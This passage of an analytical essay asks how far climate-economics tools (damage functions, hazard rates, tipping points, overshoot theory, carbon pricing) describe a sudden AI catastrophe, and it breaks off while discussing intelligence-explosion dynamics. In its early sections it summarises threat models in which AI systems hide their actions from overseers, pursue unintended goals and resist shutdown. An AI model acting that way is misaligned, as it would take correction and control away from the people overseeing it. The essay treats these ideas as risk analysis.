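# Tipping points, fat tails and irreversibility: how far climate economics describes sudden AI catastrophe

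## How climate economics usually counts damage, and what is claimed about AI

Climate economics weighs the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions against the harm from warming. Its best-known models assume that this harm grows gradually with temperature. Economists have also developed theories of harm that doesn't follow this pattern. Some deal with tipping points, levels of pressure beyond which a system's own feedbacks move it to a different state. Others deal with very unlikely and very bad outcomes, or with the value of delaying an irreversible step. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use climate change as a comparison when they discuss a danger that some researchers expect from advanced systems, a sudden and permanent loss of human control. How well the comparison holds depends on what the climate models assume and what those researchers claim.

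### The smooth damage curve

An integrated assessment model joins a model of the economy to a simple model of the climate, so that economists can trace how a tonne of carbon dioxide affects human welfare. The most widely used is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. It dates from around 1990, and the Yale economist William Nordhaus has revised it ever since. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version. In the model, people produce goods with capital and labour, and production emits greenhouse gases. The gases accumulate and, with some delay, warm the planet, which destroys a share of output. People consume or invest what remains after that loss and the cost of cutting emissions. A computer searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that yields the highest total welfare over the coming centuries.

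The link that matters most for AI is the one from warming to lost output, which economists call the damage function. The working-paper version, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), gives it as

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

where T is warming in degrees Celsius above the preindustrial level and Ω is the share of world output lost. Three degrees of warming cost 3.1 percent of output and six degrees 12.5 percent. Each further tenth of a degree costs a little more than the last: about 0.14 percent of output if the planet is already 2°C warmer, 0.21 percent if it is 3°C warmer. No temperature on this curve is special. The best policy in the model therefore lets warming reach 2.6°C in 2100, well past the 2°C limit of the Paris Agreement, and Barrage and Nordhaus give the reason themselves: damages have no kink at 2°C.

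Of the 3.1 percent loss at 3°C of warming, 1.6 points come from a survey of published damage studies, one point from a study of climate tipping points, and half a point from the authors' judgement about missing effects. They fitted the curve to warming of up to 4°C, and they warn that its quadratic form does not account for possible thresholds.

### Utility, discounting and hazard rates

To turn lost output into lost welfare, economists need a rule for how much consumption is worth to the people who have it. The usual one is

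U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

where C is consumption per person and η, relative risk aversion, says how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. (If η is exactly 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C.) An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

Expected utility applies the rule to gambles by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An even chance of consuming 50 or 150 averages 100, but a person with η of 1 would accept as little as a certain 87 instead, and a person with η of 2 would accept 75. The higher η is, the more the bad outcome counts. Some literatures write η as γ, θ or φ. Barrage and Nordhaus set it at 1.5 in DICE, where it governs how consumption trades off between generations, and they do not use it to represent risk aversion. Most work on catastrophe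 uses the same η for both purposes.

Discounting means giving later benefits less weight. Part of the discount rate is time preference, ρ, which gives welfare less weight because it comes later. The rest follows from η. If consumption per person grows at rate g, future people are richer and benefit less from an extra dollar, so the discount rate on goods is roughly ρ + ηg. With the working paper's time preference of 1 percent and growth near 2 percent, the rate is about 4 percent a year. In DICE-2023, the social cost of carbon, which is the discounted harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, is $32 at a constant discount rate of 5 percent and $485 at 1 percent.

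Nothing described so far accounts for an event that might or might not happen. Economists model such an event with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the probability of getting through t years without a catastrophe is e^(−ht), and the probability of a catastrophe within that time is 1 − e^(−ht). A hazard rate of 1 percent a year for 40 years gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent. This is less than 40 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later year only if none happened earlier. A planner who gives no weight to anything after the catastrophe can add h to the rate of time preference, so a small annual risk of extinction has the same effect in these models as a little extra impatience.

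The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied these numbers to AI. In an example from his work reported by SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, AI raises consumption fifty-fold over 40 years but carries a 1 percent chance each year of ending the world, or about one in three over the whole period. With η equal to 1, people accept that risk. Jones (2025) puts the acceptable risk at 2 percent or less once η is 2 or 3. When η is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, which rises without limit, so enough extra consumption can always compensate for a somewhat larger risk. When η is 2, utility is −1/C, which can never rise above zero. A fifty-fold increase then delivers 98 percent of everything that any amount of consumption could add, so further consumption can do little to offset a risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise reports that once η exceeds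 1, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

### The catastrophe that some AI researchers expect

In this example, Jones assumes the end of the world and only puts a price on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, separates three conditions behind the claim that AI could cause such a catastrophe. First, systems must be able to hide what they do from overseers, carry out long plans, and defeat attempts to stop them. Second, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities against human control. The most common worry here is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that nobody intended, either because its developers rewarded an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted or because it learned the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to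 collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place. Third, people must deploy such systems where they have, or can get, enough access to do harm. A system that meets all three conditions has a reason to resist shutdown, since shutdown would end its pursuit of the goal.

Experts disagree about all of this. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems fell well short of those capabilities. It also found that the length of time AI agents can work alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so any judgement about existing systems goes out of date quickly.

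The definition of loss of control in *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and the report notes that these scenarios unfold at different speeds. This section considers a narrower catastrophe, in which systems with unintended goals quickly become capable enough to escape correction and humans never regain the ability to correct or stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses "loss of control" for humans passively ceding control, which may happen slowly.

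Descriptions of sudden AI catastrophe tend to conflate four properties. The event is *abrupt* if it is over before people can respond, *unforeseen* if they did not know that it was coming or what would trigger it, *irreversible* if they cannot restore the earlier state, and *total* if nobody escapes it to recover or rebuild.

Any of these can occur without the others. A stock market crash is abrupt and usually unforeseen, but markets recover. The loss of a great ice sheet would be irreversible on any human timescale, but it could take many centuries, and scientists have been warning of it for decades. In Jones's example, the end is abrupt, irreversible and total, but everyone knows the odds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar distinction within AI risk, arguing that a disaster on the scale of civilisation need not be existential if people survive and can restore what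 they lost.

Existing definitions blur the last two properties in particular. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, placed twelve published loss-of-control scenarios on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). This adds clarity, but their gravest category, "strict" loss of control, requires the maximum on both axes, with human extinction as the example, and they leave human disempowerment outside their scope. A world in which people live comfortably but can never again overrule their machines would be irreversible without being total, and it has no obvious place in the scheme. The distinction also affects a familiar argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that existential catastrophe is different because humanity cannot learn from the mistake, and attributes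 this to irreversibility. But people can learn from an irreversible loss, as they did from the extinction of the dodo. Learning stops only if the loss is total, or if the survivors no longer have the power to act on what they know.

### Why climate looks like a poor model for AI

DICE has none of the four properties. Its damage curve has no jumps. It also leaves no room for surprise. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change*, which used the 2013 version, notes that the model has perfect foresight, so the planner knows in advance what each level of warming will cost. Damage in any year depends on that year's temperature, so if the planet cooled again, output would recover, except for the effect of lower investment in the warmer years. Losses also never come close to total. Population follows United Nations projections whatever the temperature, and the formula would not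 wipe out all output until warming reached 17°C, far beyond the range its developers vouch for.

Steve Newman contrasts this picture of climate change with AI in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from about the spring of 2023. Newman writes that each tenth of a degree of warming makes things somewhat worse, and that 1.5°C and 2°C are rallying cries rather than properties of the climate. Most harms from AI also look gradual to Newman, with more capability bringing more spam, job loss and automated crime but no tipping point. The "one big exception" is the threshold at which AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that threshold is, so it can't serve as a safety target. Newman adds that humanity could never recover from the worst AI outcome, and that AI capability might leap without warning, whereas major climate events unfold more slowly.

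Most of this is persuasive as a description of everyday harms, but the comparison is weaker for tipping points. In a footnote to the passage on climate, Newman concedes that a tipping point would change matters, but says that the significance of such points is debated and that no one knows precisely where they lie. The last point appears almost word for word in the essay's discussion of loss of control. The contrast therefore arises partly because Newman sets aside the thresholds in climate change while keeping the one in AI.

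Two pieces from 2026 question the contrast between smooth climate damage and sudden AI catastrophe. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the research institute Resources for the Future, describes AI as "like climate change on steroids", with dangers that are global, possibly existential, possibly irreversible, and years rather than decades away. It draws on the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that a small chance of climate catastrophe can justify strong policy, so it starts from the uncertain extremes rather than the smooth damage curve. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a writer with a career in climate advocacy, argues that campaigners turned 1.5°C into a cliff edge when the science described many separate thresholds at different temperatures. It suggests that AI too may have no identifiable point at which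 it flips overnight from safe to dangerous.

The smooth curve is only part of what climate economists teach. Wichman's course notes, *what don't we know about climate change?*, also cover tipping points, irreversible change and fat tails, which are probability distributions where the likelihood of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Rejecting the climate comparison because DICE is smooth leaves these topics unaddressed.

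### Differences of degree and of kind

AI and climate change differ in many ways, but most of the differences do not matter to the economics. A difference is one of degree if the climate model still works with other numbers in it, and one of kind if an assumption of the model fails and no change of numbers would make the model work.

DICE has examples of both differences in degree and differences in kind. Larger damages are a difference in degree. When Barrage and Nordhaus ran their model with losses of 9 percent of output at three degrees, nearly three times their own estimate, the social cost of carbon rose from $50 to $124 and everything else worked as before. A threshold is a difference in kind, because a quadratic damage curve has no kink whatever its coefficient. Extinction is too, because population is fixed from outside the model, so no level of damage kills anyone. The hazard-rate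 model that Jones applied to AI can represent extinction, because it is built on a probability of not surviving. Whether a harm differs in degree or in kind therefore depends on the particular model and assumption, and a failure in DICE doesn't show that the rest of climate economics fails.

Passing the test is also a modest achievement, because a model may need only a different number and still nobody may know what that number is. On how likely the AI scenarios are, the Resources commentary says "I don't know." Newman's unknown threshold is a harder case. If researchers could put odds on where it lies, the problem would differ from climate only in degree. But to do that, they need a scale on which to place the threshold. Climate scientists can use the amount of warming, which anyone can measure. Newman lists the lack of a similarly objective measure of AI capability among the reasons AI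 is the harder problem.

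## Climate tipping points and how economists price them

Since 2008 climate scientists have tried to estimate the levels of global warming at which large parts of the climate system would change state. These estimates have shifted a good deal in the past few years. Economists have tried to work out how much the risk of crossing these tipping points should add to the price of carbon. Their answers range from an increase of about a quarter to a nearly eightfold increase.

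### How a system tips

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. The surface water cools and partly evaporates as it travels, which makes it colder, saltier and dense enough to sink, and this sinking keeps the current moving. Rain and meltwater make the northern surface water fresher and lighter, so it sinks less easily. If the current weakens, it carries less salt north, which makes the water there lighter still and weakens the current further.

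Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, capture this feedback in a single equation, which descends from a model of 1961 by the oceanographer Henry Stommel:

dy/dt = F − y × [1 + 6.2 × (1 − y)²]

F is the fresh water entering the North Atlantic, and y is a rescaled measure of salinity. The strength of the current is about two sverdrups (two million cubic metres a second) times the term in square brackets.

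The system is in equilibrium when y stops changing, which happens when F equals the second term. The only equilibrium has a strong current if F is below 0.96 and a weak current if F is above 1.30. Between those values, the model has both equilibria and a third between them that is unstable, meaning any small disturbance from it grows.

Suppose F rises slowly. At 1.2 the current still runs at about 8 sverdrups. At 1.30 the strong state disappears, and the current falls to about 2. If F then falls back to 1.2, the current stays near 2, because the weak state is stable there too. The strong current returns only when F drops below 0.96, a quarter less than the level that caused the collapse. Scientists call this dependence on F's earlier values hysteresis.

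The Greenland ice sheet shows the same pattern on the temperature scale. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) puts the threshold for its collapse at about 1.5°C of warming. But evidence from past climates and models indicates that ice grows to cover the whole island only when warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5°C, so cooling the planet back to 1.4°C of warming after a collapse would not restore the ice sheet.

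Armstrong McKay and colleagues define a tipping point as a level of warming beyond which a change perpetuates itself and has large effects. The change doesn't have to be abrupt, and in special cases it can be reversible. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice does not meet this definition, although it is happening fast. Open water absorbs more sunlight than ice, which speeds up the melting, but this feedback is too weak to keep the loss going if warming stopped. Most positive feedbacks in the climate similarly amplify a change without making it self-perpetuating.

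### Where the thresholds may lie

*Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (Lenton, Held and colleagues, 2008) contains the first list of tipping elements, which are large parts of the climate system that have a tipping point. The list had nine entries. In 2022 Armstrong McKay and colleagues reassessed the evidence from past climates, observations and models and listed sixteen. Ten of them appear below, with the best estimate first and the range in brackets.

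| Tipping element | Threshold (°C of warming) | Years the change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet, collapse | 1.5 (0.8–3) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet, collapse | 1.5 (1–3) | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Low-latitude coral reefs, die-off | 1.5 (1–2) | 10 |
| Labrador and Irminger Seas, end of deep mixing | 1.8 (1.1–3.8) | 10 (5–50) |
| Mountain glaciers, loss | 2 (1.5–3) | 200 (50–1,000) |
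| Amazon rainforest, dieback | 3.5 (2–6) | 100 (50–200) |
| AMOC, collapse | 4 (1.4–8) | 50 (15–300) |
| Boreal permafrost, collapse | 4 (3–6) | 50 (10–300) |
| Arctic winter sea ice, collapse | 6.3 (4.5–8.7) | 20 (10–100) |
| East Antarctic ice sheet, collapse | 7.5 (5–10) | more than 10,000 |

The ranges are wide and have changed over time. In 2008 the range for West Antarctica was 3.5 to 5.5°C, entirely above the current range. The 2022 list dropped three of the original nine elements (Arctic summer sea ice, the El Niño cycle and the Indian summer monsoon). Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, part of a 2025 report from a project at the University of Exeter, cites new modelling that supports tipping in the monsoon, though it calls the evidence limited. It also places the likely threshold of the AMOC around 2°C, half the best estimate from 2022.

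Scientists are more confident that warming has reached the threshold for coral reefs than for any other tipping element. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, put the threshold at 1 to 1.5°C, with a central estimate of 1.2°C, and current warming at about 1.35°C. Warming had passed the central estimate by 2023, but the project did not announce a crossing then. By 2025, a calendar year had exceeded 1.5°C, and dangerous heat had hit more than 80 percent of the world's warm-water reefs during a bleaching event from 2023 to 2025. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* gives a probability above 99 percent that these reefs tip even if warming stabilises at 1.5°C.

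The reefs have changed less than this suggests. *Coral recovery time cut short by warming oceans* (Lyne 2026), a university report on the most comprehensive global survey so far, states that hard coral cover has fallen by almost 10 percent over four decades. The survey also found that damaging events now return before recovering corals can mature and reproduce. In October, *Most of the World's Shallow Coral Reefs Could Collapse* (Tomassoni 2026) reported an assessment by the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which finds that the vast majority of shallow reefs could cease to function as habitat by 2075. Reefs can have passed their threshold while the collapse is still mostly ahead, because the threshold is the temperature at which decline becomes self-sustaining, and the decline itself takes time. Reefs are also an imperfect example of tipping. Bleaching is a local process, and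 the reefs count as one element only because warming pushes so many of them over their own limits at about the same time.

The AMOC may have no threshold temperature. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide at three speeds in the same climate model. When it rose by 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year, the circulation began to collapse at about 2°C of warming. When it rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation was still stable at 5.5°C. Slow warming gives the deep ocean time to adjust along with the surface, whereas under fast warming the surface water becomes lighter first and stops sinking. Carbon dioxide has lately been rising by 2.6 parts per million a year, close to the middle of the three rates.

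This result comes from one model, and the experiment includes a constant extra inflow of fresh water to correct for the model's tendency to make the circulation too stable. If the result holds up, the danger depends on how fast the planet warms as well as how much. A model in which risk depends on temperature alone would then have the wrong structure, and changing the numbers in it would not fix that.

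Specialists disagree about whether the AMOC will tip. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. They broadly expected the circulation to weaken and thought it plausible that it has more than one stable state, but they disagreed on whether realistic emissions could push it from one to another. They agreed that the statistical warning signs used in many papers, such as slower recovery from small disturbances, are not yet reliable enough to detect an approaching tipping point in the real ocean.

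### Going past a threshold and coming back

A threshold is the level of pressure beyond which a system can no longer remain in its old state. After crossing it, the system still takes time to leave that state, and it can return if the pressure drops soon enough.

Ritchie and colleagues worked out how much time that gives. For a temporary overshoot in which the excess rises and falls symmetrically, a system escapes tipping if

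χ < 16 × τ² / t²

where t is the time spent above the threshold and τ is the system's own time scale, measured by how quickly it recovers from small disturbances. χ is the size of the overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the level at which warming finally settles. Twice as long above the threshold means that only a quarter of the excess is safe.

If the threshold is 4°C and the temperature finally settles at 1.5°C, which is 2.5°C lower, an overshoot of 1°C gives χ = 0.4. The system then survives if it spends less than about 6.3 times τ above the threshold. With an overshoot of 2°C, the limit is 4.5 times τ. These limits are about 630 and 450 years for a system with a τ of a century, but only about 6.3 and 4.5 years for one with a τ of a year.

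In their model of the AMOC, Ritchie and colleagues compared two such paths. On one, warming exceeded the 4°C threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The current fell from 9 sverdrups to 2 and stayed there. On the other, warming exceeded the threshold by 2°C but settled within 1,150 years, and the current recovered. Ritchie and colleagues also compared an ice cap with a 2°C threshold to the Amazon forest, which has a higher threshold but responds much faster. When warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years in all to settle at 1.5°C, the ice cap was lost but the forest survived. When warming peaked at 5°C but settled within 120 years, the forest died and the ice cap remained.

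The duration of an overshoot matters most for slow elements, while its peak matters most for fast ones. *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) applies this theory to the 2022 list. If warming stabilises at 2°C, four to seven elements will most likely tip. If it peaks at 2°C but spends only a century above 1.5°C, the number falls to between two and four. For a peak of 3°C, the same time limit reduces the number from between eight and eleven to about four. Keeping the peak below 2.5°C and the time above 1.5°C under 30 years might prevent any from tipping.

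The last claim now looks weaker for corals because it relies on the 2022 estimate of 1.5°C for their threshold. If the threshold is 1.2°C, a return to 1.5°C would leave the reefs permanently above it. The equations also assume that people can lower the temperature on schedule, which would require removing carbon dioxide from the air on a very large scale. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their paths may be impossible, and they leave out interactions between elements. The AMOC result of van Westen and colleagues is also evidence against their argument, since the damage may come from how fast the temperature rises.

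Despite these objections, climate tipping still differs from a sudden catastrophe in a way that matters for the economics. Of the four properties of a sudden catastrophe, climate tipping reliably has only irreversibility, and the change becomes irreversible only some time after the threshold is crossed.

### Risk that grows with what people have emitted

Economists were modelling this kind of danger before climate scientists had listed the tipping points. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) began a line of work in which the hazard rate of a catastrophe is not constant but depends on a stock that people control, such as accumulated pollution. In some of these models, the optimal policy is no more cautious than in a model without catastrophe.

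Suppose that people have the same welfare every year until a catastrophe, and none afterwards. With time preference ρ and hazard rate h, the expected value of the future equals 1/(ρ + h) years of welfare. If both rates are 1 percent a year, the future is worth 50 years of welfare, compared with 100 without the hazard.

If people cannot change h, the danger halves the value of every lasting benefit, including a cooler planet. The planner should therefore spend less on cutting emissions than if the catastrophe were impossible.

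Suppose that h depends on the stock of greenhouse gases, and that lower emissions would reduce it from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The value of the future would then rise from 50 to 52.6 years of welfare, so people should be willing to give up as much as 2.6 years of welfare for the reduction. This is a strong reason for caution, but it weakens as the danger increases. If h starts at 10 percent, reducing it to 9.9 percent is worth only 0.08 years, or about a month, because the catastrophe will probably come soon anyway.

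Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, modeled a changing stock of pollution and found that a risk of collapse makes the future count for less but also makes additional pollution more dangerous. Either effect can be larger, so the best policy may be cleaner or dirtier than it would be without the risk of catastrophe.

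*Optimal management with potential regime shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2011) identifies when the answer is clear. It considers the manager of a natural resource, such as a fish stock, who faces a possible shift in the system. The shift may wipe out the stock or permanently slow its growth, and the manager may or may not be able to affect the probability of the shift.

If the manager has no influence over the shift and it would wipe out the fish, the best policy is to catch more now, before they are gone. If the manager has no influence and the shift would only slow growth, the best policy before the shift stays the same. If a larger stock makes the shift less likely and the shift would only slow growth, the manager should catch fewer fish. Clarke and Reed had studied the remaining case, in which the manager can influence a shift that would wipe out the fish, and the best policy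 there depends on the numbers.

Most climate tipping points resemble the case of slower growth. After a collapse of the AMOC, people would still have an economy and a climate to manage, and their earlier efforts to limit warming would still be useful, which supports caution. A permanent loss of human control over AI looks more like the loss of the whole stock, since people could no longer decide what happened to anything they had saved. In that case, these models do not show that restraint is always the better choice. The answer depends on how large the risk is and how much of it restraint removes.

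All of this assumes that the danger continues for as long as the stock of greenhouse gases stays high. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, compared this case with one in which catastrophe strikes when the stock crosses a fixed but unknown level. In the second case, holding the stock constant is safe, because the threshold must be above any level already reached without harm. There may then be a range of stocks at which the planner does best to hold the stock constant. Raising it could trigger the catastrophe, and lowering it would sacrifice income without reducing the risk.

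The choice between the two forms matters a great deal in practice, because stopping is enough if danger depends on reaching new levels, but not if it depends on the time spent at a high level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds on this literature in a model of AI development that includes both forms, as state hazard (danger that builds up with time at a given level of capability) and step hazard (danger from moving to a higher level).

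### What it means to have got this far

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) uses a model based on DICE in which a planner learns about an unknown tipping threshold as the planet warms. The planner does not know the temperature at which the climate will tip, but sees each period whether it has tipped. If warming reaches 2°C and the climate has not tipped, the planner rules out any lower threshold.

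Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1.5 to 4°C. The range is 2.5°C wide, so at 1.5°C of warming, the next 0.1°C has a 0.1/2.5, or 4 percent, chance of crossing the threshold. If warming reaches 2°C without crossing it, 2°C of the range remains, and the chance for the next 0.1°C rises to 0.1/2, or 5 percent. At 3°C, with the threshold still uncrossed, the chance is 10 percent.

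So each further step of warming is riskier than the last if no tipping point has been crossed, but the total remaining risk falls as the planner nears a fixed stopping temperature. A planner who expects to stop at 2.5°C faces a total risk of 40 percent at 1.5°C, and 25 percent after reaching 2°C safely. The planner can reduce the risk to zero at any point by stopping further warming. If temperature rises by a quarter of a degree per decade, the 4 percent risk from the next tenth of a degree at 1.5°C is spread over four years, at about 1 percent a year.

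The rising risk comes from the assumption that a threshold certainly exists and lies below 4°C. If there is instead an even chance at the start that no threshold exists, the next 0.1°C carries a risk of 2 percent at 1.5°C, 2.2 percent at 2°C and 2.9 percent at 3°C. The risk rises much more slowly because every safe step also makes it more likely that there is no threshold. If warming reaches 3°C without crossing one, the chance that one exists has dropped from 50 percent to 29 percent. How alarmed or reassured people should be after each safe step therefore depends on what they believed at the start, and for most climate elements those beliefs come from a handful of models and distant episodes in the Earth's past.

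*Watch Your Step* models tipping as a change in how the climate behaves, rather than as direct damage. After tipping, either temperature responds more strongly to carbon dioxide or the natural processes that remove it from the air weaken. Lemoine and Traeger separate two reasons to emit less. Each tonne emitted raises the probability of tipping, and it also makes the world worse if tipping happens later. Together, these effects raise the optimal carbon tax, increasingly so over time, and lower the optimal peak temperature by up to half a degree.

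The planner in this model learns at once whether a step was safe. Crépin and Nævdal (2020) object in *Inertia Risk* that real systems rarely work like that. They make the hazard depend on a slower variable that lags behind human pressure on the system, much as deep-ocean temperature lags behind air temperature.

In the example above, suppose warming rises from 1.5 to 2°C in 20 years, and a collapse becomes visible 20 years after the crossing that caused it. If nothing has happened by 2°C, this shows only that the threshold was not at 1.5°C or below, which the planner already believed. There is a 20 percent chance that the planet has crossed it since. Even if people stop all warming now, they will have to wait up to 20 years to learn whether they stopped in time. With this delay, nobody can know that they have reached the safe stopping point Tsur and Zemel describe.

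The problem is extreme for ice sheets. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report that Thwaites, a large glacier in West Antarctica, is retreating by about a kilometre a year and may already be certain to collapse eventually. The continued presence of ice in West Antarctica is therefore almost no evidence about whether current temperatures are safe.

The same physics also gives delay an advantage. A system that tips slowly can still be saved if the temperature falls back quickly enough. To lower the temperature only when necessary, people would need to know which threshold they had crossed, and the experts at the 2026 workshop do not trust the available warning signs to show this. The remaining option is to lower the temperature without knowing whether it was necessary.

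### What tipping points add to the cost of carbon

Economists usually express the effect of tipping points as a change in the social cost of carbon. *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) gives the highest of the well-known estimates. They added five tipping elements to a version of DICE, with probabilities from a survey of experts, and let each event change the odds of the others. The social cost of carbon rose from $15 a tonne to $116. The best policy in the model ended emissions by mid-century and kept warming below 1.5°C.

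In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) estimated that tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent. They combined the existing economic models of eight tipping points into one model with separate damages for 180 countries. Their distribution has a long upper tail, with about a 10 percent chance that tipping points more than double the social cost of carbon. Barrage and Nordhaus took the one percentage point for tipping in the DICE damage curve from this study.

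Several choices separate the two results, starting with the attitude to risk. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek use separate numbers for aversion to risk and for trade-offs between generations instead of a single η, so their planner can strongly dislike gambles without heavily discounting the distant future. Part of the increase from $15 to $116 comes from this change in preferences combined with the risk of tipping, so the climate alone doesn't explain all of it.

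The two models also treat damage differently. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek assign each tipping event a permanent loss of world output, with the largest loss, up to 15 percent, assigned to a collapse of the AMOC. These figures are judgements, because nobody has observed such a loss. Dietz and colleagues instead calculate how each event changes temperature or sea level, then use estimates of how those changes affect national economies. In their model, a weaker AMOC slightly lowers the social cost of carbon, because it cools parts of the northern hemisphere that warming would otherwise heat.

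The estimates also depend heavily on when the damage occurs. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, a dollar of damage a century from now counts for 2 cents, and a dollar of damage two centuries from now counts for a twenty-fifth of a cent. At that rate, the loss of an ice sheet over a thousand years counts for almost nothing, even though it would change every coastline. Dietz and colleagues find that the ice sheets add only a few percent. The largest contributions come from thawing permafrost and from methane hydrates, frozen deposits of methane under the sea floor, which would add to warming sooner.

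A year later, Armstrong McKay and colleagues classed the hydrates, the largest entry in the best-known estimate of the cost of tipping points, as a feedback without a threshold rather than a tipping point. Hydrates would thaw in many places at different temperatures and release methane roughly in proportion to warming.

Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2022) attacked the estimate in a letter titled *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled with the scientific literature*. Their main evidence is a summary figure in the original paper, which shows tipping points reducing world consumption by about 1 percent at 3°C of warming and by about 1.4 percent at 6°C. At 6°C, nearly every element in the table above would be past its best-estimate threshold. Keen and colleagues argue that no one who takes the physical science seriously could believe that so much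 upheaval would do so little economic damage. They blame the method of estimating damage from the way incomes vary with temperature in the present climate. That relationship gives no information about a world without the AMOC or the Amazon forest.

The 1.4 percent figure covers only the loss that tipping adds to the damage from 6°C of warming itself, so it is less absurd than it first looks. In their published reply, Dietz and colleagues defended the exercise as informative but accepted that the estimates are probably a lower bound. Their original paper had said much the same, because the literature they drew on left out some tipping points, most interactions between them and many kinds of harm.

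Both the objection to the number and the defence of the method seem right, since a synthesis can't include damage that no earlier study has modelled. The 25 percent figure fairly summarises what economists had managed to represent by 2021, but it is a poor guide to how bad tipping would be. The eightfold increase in Cai, Lenton and Lontzek doesn't fill the gap, because its large losses are assumptions. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) gives a result between the two. In its model, accounting for three interacting tipping points nearly doubles the best carbon tax and lowers peak warming by about 1°C. Two of the three change how the climate and the carbon cycle respond to emissions, and the third makes economic damage rise more steeply with warming.

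More recent work shows how easily single entries can change. *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake and increases the social cost of carbon* (Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo, 2025) adds a channel that earlier economic studies left out. A weaker circulation carries less carbon into the deep ocean, so more stays in the air and warms the planet. This raises the social cost of carbon and counteracts the apparent benefit of a cooler north. On wider social harm, Global Tipping Points acknowledges that its 2025 analysis relies heavily on studies of ordinary climate impacts, and it rejects the usual practice of multiplying each impact's probability by its size. It proposes registers that trace how one failure leads to others through food supplies, energy systems and national security. These registers may describe the danger better, but they don't produce a price for a tonne of carbon.

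## Whether AI development has tipping points

A climate tipping point is a level, usually of global temperature, beyond which a change keeps itself going. The equivalent scale for AI would be capability, and people who worry about advanced AI point to two levels of it. The first is where AI systems do so much of the work of AI research that progress speeds up with no further help. The second is where a system could defeat every attempt to stop it. Discussions of sudden catastrophe often merge the two, since runaway progress might produce a system too strong to stop before anyone had prepared for it. But they depend on different mechanisms, and only the first fits the climate definition.

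### When AI research speeds itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a modern version of this argument. As AI systems get better and faster at research and development, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. This feedback loop alone does not guarantee an explosion, because discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones.

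Economists who study growth have an equation for this contest, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent work applies it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, measured by how much research a given stock of chips can do, and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is positive, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L is constant, the growth rate of A falls. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

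The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. If research input grows steadily, r is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of input. When r is above 1, each doubling of input improves the software by more than enough to double the input again.

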